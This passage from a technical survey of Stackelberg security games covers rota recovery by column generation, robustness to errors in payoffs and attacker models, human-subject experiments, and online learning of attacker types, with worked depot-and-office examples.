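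The theorem also seems to need a condition that Xu does not state. To keep an attacker at the intended target, the defender may want less coverage there, which gives that target a negative weight. If guards can leave out any target, they skip that one. Otherwise, the defender needs a method that also handles negative weights.

Xu sets aside games with several attacker types, and only half of the result carries over to them. Assignments that make the game hard against one attacker also make it hard against several, because one attacker is a special case. But easy assignments no longer guarantee an easy game, since the hardness proof by Li and colleagues uses identical guards who each cover a single target, for whom the test is very simple. The number of attackers and the guards' duties are therefore separate sources of difficulty. If the number of attackers is fixed, only the duties matter,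 because there are polynomially many attack patterns and an easy test (for weights of either sign) makes the linear program for each pattern easy too.

### Recovering a rota by column generation

Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues (*Omega*, 2024; preprint 2023) give a two-stage method for guards with more complicated duties. It first finds the best coverage and then builds a rota for it.

The first stage solves ERASER or MIP-p-S with constraints that describe exactly the implementable coverages. These constraints are a perfect formulation, a set of linear inequalities whose corners are all actual guard assignments. For identical guards who each protect a single target, the usual limits on coverage already have this property. Adding a minimum and maximum number of guards for each district, perhaps to keep policing fair, preserves it. For guards who protect one or two neighbouring targets, the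 number of inequalities grows exponentially, but the solver can add only those that its current solution violates.

The second stage uses column generation, which starts with a few assignments and adds others as they are needed. A small linear program gives the current assignments the probabilities that leave the smallest shortfall, meaning the unmet coverage plus the share of nights without an assignment. It also puts a price on each target. An assignment is worth adding if the prices of the targets it protects, together with a price for using up a night, add up to more than zero. Finding the best candidate is Xu's test again. For the coverage of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, it could go like this:

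1. Start with targets 1 and 2. Using this pair on 60% of nights gives target 2 all its coverage. The other targets still lack 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and 40% of nights have no assignment, so the shortfall is 1.2.
2. The prices are now −2 at target 2 and 1 at the other targets. Targets 1 and 3 are among the best pairs, and adding them reduces the shortfall to 0.9.
3. Target 1 now has all its coverage, and its price is −2, while the others have a price of 1. Adding targets 2 and 4 brings the shortfall to zero, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

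Several pairs tie at each step, and other choices lead to other rotas. If the solver had added targets 3 and 4 in the last step, it would have used the three pairs with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

The method also detects coverage that no rota can achieve. For the two patrols that seem to protect all four targets, the shortfall is still 1 when the search finds no more useful assignments.

Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues compared the two-stage method with branch-and-price, which runs column generation inside the branch-and-bound search. The table gives times in seconds for two kinds of game. In one, eight guards protect 30 single targets. In the other, the defender protects just enough links to keep a network of 40 nodes connected, and each attacker strikes a link.

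| Game | Attackers | Two stages, with MIP-p-S | Of which recovering the rota | Branch-and-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single targets | 2 | 3.1 | 0.01 | 4.4 |
| Single targets | 4 | 4.4 | 0.01 | 77 |
| Single targets | 8 | 21 | 0.01 | Unfinished after 3 hours |
| Network | 2 | 13.6 | 0.10 | 4.2 |
| Network | 4 | 40 | 0.11 | 509 |
| Network | 6 | 777 | 0.08 | Unfinished after 3 hours |

Each network row comes from a single random game, and times vary a lot between games. In another game with six attackers, the two stages took 52 seconds and branch-and-price took 7,012. With two attackers, branch-and-price can be faster. Recovering the rota took 0.15 seconds or less in every listed game, so nearly all of the two-stage method's time goes on working out which targets the attackers will strike.

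### When targets cost different amounts to guard

The two stages need a manageable description of the implementable coverages, and when Xu's test is NP-hard, there is probably no such description. A daily budget is enough to cause this. Suppose guarding any one of three sites costs 6 a night and the defender can spend 10 a night. A program that limits only the expected cost allows a coverage of 5/9 at each site. But the defender can guard only one site a night, so the best equal coverage is 1/3.

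Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024) solve this game with branch-and-price in *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game*. They add constraints that tighten the LP relaxation, which makes the search about twice as fast as standard branch-and-price.

A defender should check which kind of budget applies before taking this route. If the limit of 10 is an average over the season, the defender can achieve a coverage of 5/9 after all by guarding two sites on two nights in three and one site on the other nights, chosen at random each night.

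## Errors in the probabilities and in the model of the attackers

The best plan usually leaves an attacker exactly at a switching point, so a small error in the estimates can lead that attacker to choose a different target. The defender can check how much harm an error would do by keeping the plan fixed, changing one input at a time and recalculating the attackers' best responses.

### Testing the plan for the depot and the office

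The defender can lose more when the guard is more effective than assumed. If the guard is at the depot on 8/9 of nights and an attack on the guarded depot succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.3, A expects 2.78 at the depot and 3.67 at the office, so A joins B at the office. The defender's total loss rises from 8.07 to 8.80. A defender who knew the true probability would reduce coverage of the depot to 0.80, where A is willing to stay at the depot, and would lose only 7.48.

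If the true figure is 0.4, A still attacks the depot but succeeds more often, and the loss is 8.96. Knowing the true figure would help little, because even the best plan, a guard at the depot every night, loses 8.80.

| Coverage of the depot | Loss if the true figure is 0.2 | Loss if it is 0.3 | Loss if it is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.48 | 8.28 | 9.08 |
| 0.85 | 8.52 | 8.16 | 9.01 |
| 8/9 | 8.80 | 8.07 | 8.96 |
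| Best plan for that figure | 7.48 | 8.07 | 8.80 |

At a coverage of 0.85, A expects a payoff of $1.35 + 8.5p$ at the depot, where $p$ is A's probability of success when the depot is guarded, and 3.55 at the office. A stays at the depot as long as $p$ is at least 0.26. This coverage lowers the defender's expected payoff by 0.09 and protects against overestimating $p$ by 0.04, but not by 0.1.

The same calculation for the other inputs shows which estimates matter most.

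| Input | Estimate | A stays at the depot (coverage 0.85) if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the depot, guarded | 0.3 | at least 0.26 |
| Success at the depot, unguarded | 0.9 | at least 0.67 |
| Success at the office, guarded | 0.2 | at most 0.67 |
| Success at the office, unguarded | 0.8 | at most 0.88 |
| Value of the depot to A | 10 | at least 9.1 |
| Value of the office to A | 5 | at most 5.5 |

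The guard is at the depot on 85% of nights, so the probabilities for a guarded depot and an unguarded office matter most. A defender with money for one test should use it on one of these. Errors about B hardly matter, because B would switch from the office to the depot only if it valued the depot at more than 14.5, rather than the assumed 4.

These limits apply to one error at a time. If the guarded figure at the depot is 0.28 and the unguarded figure at the office is 0.85, each is within its limit, but A still moves to the office.

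Suppose the defender knows only that an attack on the depot succeeds with probability between 0.2 and 0.4 when the depot is guarded. Minimising the largest possible loss gives a coverage of 0.907 and a loss of at most 8.93. The defender can instead limit the regret, which is the gap between the plan's loss and the loss of the best plan for the true probability. This gives a coverage of 0.80 and a regret of at most 0.28, compared with up to 1.45 for the 0.907 plan. Regret seems the better guide here, because the largest loss occurs when the guard is weak, and no plan reduces that loss much.

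### Payoffs known only as ranges

Checking cases by hand becomes impractical with many targets. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, give the defender only a lowest and a highest possible value for each of the attacker's payoffs. Let $A_t^{\min}(c_t)$ and $A_t^{\max}(c_t)$ be the lowest and highest payoffs that the attacker could expect at target $t$. The attacker can always secure

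$$R(c) = \max_t A_t^{\min}(c_t),$$

so it might strike any target in the set $\Lambda(c) = \{t : A_t^{\max}(c_t) \ge R(c)\}$. The defender chooses $c$ to maximise the worst payoff in that set, $\min_{t \in \Lambda(c)} D_t(c_t)$.

For example, suppose A's value for the office lies between 4.5 and 5.5. A can expect at most $1.1 + 3.3x$ there and $9 - 6x$ at the depot, so the office enters the set when coverage reaches 0.849. Just below that point the defender loses 8.16. Widening the range increases the extra loss only until coverage falls to 0.8125, where A's choice no longer matters to the defender, so the extra loss is never more than 0.18.

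Kiekintveld and colleagues solve the problem for one attacker by guessing a payoff $D$ for the defender and checking whether the guards can guarantee it.

1. Pick one target and assume that it determines $R$. Give it just enough coverage to secure $D$ if the attacker strikes it, which is $(D - D_t^u)/(D_t^g - D_t^u)$. This fixes $R$.
2. Cover each other target either enough to secure $D$ there or enough to push its highest payoff below $R$, whichever takes less. Add more if its lowest payoff would otherwise exceed $R$.
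3. If the coverages add up to no more than the number of guards, the defender can guarantee $D$ and tries a higher value. If not, repeat with a different target in step 1, and lower $D$ if every target fails.

(The printed formulas subtract the fraction in step 1 from 1, and so give the coverage to the wrong side. Anyone programming the method should use the version above.)

With $n$ targets, each guess takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2$ and halves the range of possible values for $D$. In tests on random games, the method solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact mixed-integer program needed for games with 300. With several attackers the problem is NP-hard, because it is already NP-hard in the special case where the payoffs are known exactly. The method also requires the defender's payoffs to be known, so it does not cover errors in the success probabilities,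 which change both sides' payoffs. Those errors need the kind of direct check used above.

The evidence for these plans comes from simulation. In 200 random games, the interval plan slightly lowered the defender's payoff against an attacker whose payoffs were exactly as estimated, but it improved the guaranteed payoff. In other games, the attacker's payoffs followed a known probability distribution. Plans that used only the average payoffs did poorly throughout. The interval plans did better than the leading sampling method for uniform distributions and slightly worse for bell-shaped ones. However, Kiekintveld and colleagues tried eight interval widths in each setting and kept the best, which a defender who doesn't know the true distribution cannot do.

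### Attackers who misjudge the coverage or settle for less

Even with the right payoffs, an attacker may not find the best target. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) adapted the airport solver DOBSS to two human weaknesses. People who have seen little evidence tend to assume that all possibilities are equally likely, which psychologists call anchoring. People also settle for options nearly as good as the best.

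If $m$ guards protect $n$ targets, an anchored attacker perceives the coverage

$$c'_t = \alpha\,\frac{m}{n} + (1-\alpha)\,c_t ,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 for a perfect observer to 1 for someone who has seen nothing. As in the robust equilibrium of Gan and colleagues, the defender then plans for the worst of the targets whose payoff under $c'$ is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best. In the ERASER program, this means letting several $q_{i,t}$ equal 1 and using the constraint

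$$\varepsilon(1-q_{i,t}) \le v_i - A_{i,t}(c'_t),$$

which forces $q_{i,t} = 1$ at every target within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Each of those targets then limits the defender's payoff $f_i$. A second set of yes-or-no variables keeps $v_i$ equal to the best payoff.

In the depot and office game, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ lowers coverage to $(8-\varepsilon)/9$ and raises the defender's loss by $0.27\varepsilon$, until coverage reaches 0.8125. Planning for anchoring raises coverage instead. With $\alpha = 0.2$, A perceives a coverage of 8/9 as 0.81, so the defender could raise coverage to 0.986 before A left, and would lose only 7.83. But if A observed the true probabilities, A would go to the office and the loss would be 9.50. Planning for anchoring therefore risks a larger loss if the attacker doesn't make that mistake, whereas a tolerance accepts a somewhat higher loss to protect against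 near-best choices.

Pita and colleagues tested the method, called COBRA, on 218 people, who played 2,960 games in all. In each game, three pirates guarded eight doors and the player chose one door to rob. Players started with 8 dollars and won or lost 15 cents per point. They saw either 0, 5 or 20 past positions of the pirates, or the exact probabilities. Each setting had 40 players.

In the first of four payoff tables, when players could see the exact probabilities, the pirates lost an average of 2.19 under the DOBSS plan and 0.33 under a version of COBRA that kept $\alpha$ at 0.37. Because the players had complete information, $\alpha$ should have been zero, yet the version with $\alpha = 0$ did worse. Perhaps people discount probabilities even when they can read them, but the result also shows that nobody knew in advance which $\alpha$ to use.

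With the third payoff table and the exact probabilities, DOBSS was significantly better than every alternative. Pita and colleagues later found parameters that beat it, but only after further experiments on the same games. The players were engineering students, and in three of the four tables, small departures from a player's best choice greatly reduced the defender's payoff. The fourth was zero-sum, so allowing for near-best choices makes no difference.

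### Attackers who choose with error

A tolerance treats a target just inside the limit as a full threat and one just outside it as no threat. Quantal response replaces this with probabilities that fall gradually as the payoff falls. Attacker $i$ strikes target $t$ with probability

$$q_{i,t}(c) = \frac{e^{\lambda A_{i,t}(c_t)}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda A_{i,s}(c_s)}},$$

and the defender minimises $\sum_i w_i \sum_t q_{i,t}(c)\,L_{i,t}(c_t)$, where $L_{i,t}$ is the loss if attacker $i$ strikes $t$. At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker picks a target at random. As $\lambda$ grows, the choice approaches the best response.

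With $\lambda = 0.8$ and a coverage of 8/9, A goes to each target half of the time, B goes to the depot 3% of the time, and the expected loss is 8.41. The best coverage against such attackers is about 0.79, with an expected loss of 8.24. If the attackers are perfectly rational, this coverage gives an expected loss of 8.30, which is 0.24 more than necessary. If they choose at random, the best plan is to guard the depot every night, with an expected loss of 7.80, so the best coverage does not always fall as attackers become less rational.

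The loss now changes smoothly, without the jumps that complicated the exact problem. It can still have several local minima, though, and its exponentials cannot be expressed in a linear program. A defender can search from several starting points and compare the results.

The appropriate value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the payoffs, so it cannot simply be copied from one study to another. Żychowski and Mańdziuk also use 0.8, but the payoffs in their games lie between −1 and 1, so their attacker is never more than five times as likely to choose one target as another. With payoffs as large as those at the depot, the same $\lambda$ can make one target several hundred times as likely to be chosen as another.

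Sinha and colleagues describe a version that does not use the attacker's payoffs. The chance of an attack on $t$ is proportional to $e^{w_t c_t + a_t}$, where $a_t$ measures the target's attractiveness and $w_t$, which is negative, measures how strongly the coverage $c_t$ deters attackers. The defender estimates $a_t$ and $w_t$ from past attacks.

In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested quantal response and prospect theory on human subjects. Prospect theory is a model in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and to losses. Pita, John and colleagues later described the quantal response method as the leading one on experimental evidence, and proposed a robust alternative, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*.

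Modelling the attackers' bias correctly may improve the defender's payoff only slightly. Żychowski and Mańdziuk simulated attackers who gave a weight of 0.5 to equal probabilities. In their smallest games, with four targets and one time step, a plan that took this bias into account earned the defender −0.468, compared with −0.470 for a plan that ignored it. They also trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff without any model of the attacker. With this method the defender earned −0.469, but the network was trained on 5,000 plans with known payoffs for each game, far more than any police force could try out.

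### Attackers with their own attitude to risk

An attacker may also prefer a likely small prize to an unlikely large one. At a coverage of 8/9, A has a 37% chance of winning 10 at the depot and a 73% chance of winning 5 at the office. The average winnings are equal, but a cautious A would choose the office.

Economists model this with a utility function $U$ that rises more slowly as the prize grows. The attacker maximises the expected value of $U$ instead of the expected prize. If $U$ is the square root, A leaves the depot at a coverage of 0.74. With the most extreme caution, A cares only about the chance of success and leaves at 0.58.

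The defender must apply $U$ to the final outcomes, a prize of 10 or nothing, because the four payoffs per target are averages and don't show the risk. Applying $U$, here the square root, to the averages (9 and 3 at the depot, 4 and 1 at the office) would put A's switching point at 0.88 instead of 0.74.

Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, assume that the defender knows the attacker is cautious, or at most neutral, but not how cautious. The defender solves

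$$\max_{c}\; \min_{t \in S(c)} D_t(c_t),$$

where $S(c)$ contains every target that is best for the attacker under at least one such $U$. For each target, a linear program can check whether a suitable $U$ exists. The algorithm, BeRRA, guesses a payoff, finds the coverage that would secure it at every target, and then removes coverage from the targets that no cautious attacker would choose.

Their example with two targets and one guard shows how large the error can be. The usual plan covers the targets with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, which leaves a risk-neutral attacker indifferent between them and gives the defender an expected payoff of 0.2 if the second is attacked. A risk-averse attacker strikes the first, where a successful attack gains less but is more likely. If the defender loses 20 when the first target is attacked unguarded, the defender's expected payoff is −11.6. Guarding the first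 target all the time would limit the loss to 1.

Ranges of payoffs cannot express caution well, because they let each target's payoffs vary separately, while an attacker applies the same $U$ to every target. Suppose one target gives the attacker 1 for success and −2 for failure, another gives 2 and −1, and both have a coverage of one half. Every attacker prefers the second, however cautious, but ranges of width 1 around the payoffs would allow either choice.

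Qian and colleagues tested their plans only in simulation. The robust plan did better than the standard plan and the interval plan when the attacker chose the target in $S(c)$ that was worst for the defender. This was guaranteed, because the robust plan maximises the defender's payoff in that case. It also did better when the attacker picked at random from $S(c)$, which is a more useful result. In zero-sum games, the attacker's risk attitude makes no difference to a defender who plans for the worst case.

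For the depot and the office, the four methods give similar advice.

| What the defender allows for | Coverage | Loss if there was no error | Loss if there was, with this plan | The same, with 8/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A values the office at up to 5.5 | 0.849 | 8.16 | 8.16 | 8.80 |
| A accepts anything less than 0.35 below the best | 0.85 | 8.16 | 8.16 | 8.80 |
| Quantal response with $\lambda = 0.8$ | 0.79 | 8.30 | 8.24 | 8.41 |
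| Any degree of caution | 0.8125 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 8.80 |

Allowing for an error lowers the defender's payoff by 0.09 to 0.24 if the error does not occur, and raises it by 0.17 to 0.64 if it does. These figures come from a small game with one attacker near a switching point, so the trade-off may be less favourable in larger games.

### What deployments have measured

Besides the schedulers for airports, flights and ports, Sinha and colleagues list trials against fare evasion on the Los Angeles metro and a patrol planner for wildlife parks. Rangers tested the planner in Malaysia and Uganda, then began using it regularly. These projects show that agencies can collect the payoffs, solve the game and follow the resulting schedule.

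The rota's effect on attacks is harder to measure. Shieh and colleagues compared Coast Guard patrols in Boston before and after PROTECT, and found that the patrols no longer followed a weekly pattern that a watcher could have learned. A Coast Guard team playing the attackers also judged that deterrence had improved. Both results concern what an attacker could learn or might think, rather than how many attacks occurred.

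Counting terrorist attacks would reveal little about whether security has improved. If a port faces an average of one attack every ten years, it has a 37% chance of going ten years without one even if its security stays the same.

Arrests are more common, but the arrest rate can stay the same when the defender's losses change. Suppose the guard arrests a fixed share of the intruders he meets. While A strikes the depot and B the office, he meets A with probability $x$ and B with probability $1-x$, so he meets one intruder for every two attacks, whatever the coverage. The arrest rate is therefore the same at $x = 5/18$, where the defender loses 9.53, as at $x = 8/9$, where the defender loses 8.07. A better test would alternate the old and new rotas at random between comparable weeks or sites and count successful attacks by place. It would still miss attackers who moved to a place outside the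 trial.

### Learning the mix of attackers from repeated attacks

When attacks are frequent, the defender can learn from them. In the depot and office game, the best coverage depends only on whether A's share of attacks is above or below 0.375. A defender who does not know the share can start with a guess, record who attacks, and recalculate.

Researchers measure such methods by their regret after $T$ rounds, which adds up the amounts by which each round's plan fell short of the best fixed plan:

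$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U(x^*) - U(x_t)\big).$$

Here $U(x)$ is the defender's expected payoff from plan $x$, $x^*$ is the best plan and $x_t$ is the plan used in round $t$. If regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

The example shows why $\sqrt{T}$ is natural. Mistakes that last a long time lose the defender little per attack. If A's true share is 0.4, the defender needs about 1,500 attacks to be reasonably sure that it exceeds 0.375, but choosing the wrong end of the range loses only 0.15 per attack. If the share is 0.7, the wrong end loses 1.91 per attack, but about ten attacks are enough to be reasonably sure.

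Personnat and colleagues study $n$ attackers, each of whom has one of $K$ types in every round. The leader knows what each type wants but not how often each appears. If the leader sees the types after each round, it can play the plan that would have done best so far. When $n$ is large, there are too many combinations of types ($K^n$) to estimate the probability of each, but the leader only needs to estimate the payoff of each plan. That payoff is linear within a best-response region, and the regret bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of regions, so it hardly grows with the number of attackers.

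If the defender sees only which targets are attacked, it has to learn about each region separately. In the example with the depot and the office, A and B strike different places when coverage is between 5/18 and 8/9, so the defender can tell which attacker it faced. Outside that range it learns nothing about the mix of attackers. The algorithm estimates the best payoff in every region, adds a bonus for regions it has rarely tried, and plays the region with the highest total.

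*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, from February 2026, drops the assumption that the leader knows the payoffs, but considers only one follower at a time. The table compares the results, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. $L$ is the number of leader actions, $A$ the number of targets and $b$ the number of bits needed to write a payoff.

| Attackers | Leader sees after each round | Regret after $T$ rounds |
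|---|---|---|
| Several, payoffs known | Types | $\sqrt{\min(L, K^n)\,T}$, or $\sqrt{\min(L, nK)\,T}$ if the types are independent |
| Several, payoffs known | Only the targets struck | $\min\big(K^n, \sqrt{n^L K^L A^{2L} L}\big)\sqrt{T}$ |
| One, payoffs unknown | Type and target | $K^2\sqrt{T}$ for a fixed $L$ |
| One, payoffs unknown | Only the target struck | At least of order $2^{2b}$ in the worst case |

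The result in the last row proves that no algorithm can guarantee low regret in every game. The proof uses games in which every attacker type reacts in a way that helps the leader only when the plan lies in one tiny region, and reacts identically to all other plans, so the leader has to try regions one by one. With 32-bit payoffs, the regret is of order $2^{64}$, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Real payoffs are unlikely to have this structure.

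When the leader does see the type, the 2026 algorithm first estimates how often each type appears and sets aside the rare ones. It then finds the regions of the common types by trying plans and observing how those types react. Finally, it discards plans that are clearly too poor and repeats the process with half the tolerance. For the depot, the defender could find A's switching point by repeated halving, trying coverages of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. After seven attacks by A, the defender would know the point to within one percentage point.

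Both papers assume that the mix of attackers stays fixed and that each attacker strikes its best target in the current round without thinking ahead. Personnat and colleagues conjecture that their approach extends to a mix that changes arbitrarily, but have not proved it. The second assumption is less plausible in security. Suppose A struck the office whenever the depot's coverage was above 0.6, to seem easy to deter. The defender would settle at about 0.6, and A's expected payoff at the depot would then be 5.4 instead of 3.67. Each pretence near that level lowers A's expected payoff by about 2.6, but the deception raises it by 1.73 on every later attack.

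These guarantees do not make the computation fast. The algorithms still have to go through the best-response regions, whose number can grow exponentially with $L$. Better learning cannot remove this obstacle, because a defender who already knew the mix could draw simulated attackers from it, run the learning algorithm against them, and take the best plan it found. A learner with low regret and a running time polynomial in $L$ would therefore solve the NP-hard planning problem quickly. Personnat and colleagues leave open whether regret polynomial in $n$, $K$ and $L$ is possible when the defender sees only which targets are attacked, but an algorithm that achieved it still could not run in polynomial time unless P equals NP. When the payoffs are unknown, the regret itself must grow exponentially with $L$, even with a single type of attacker.
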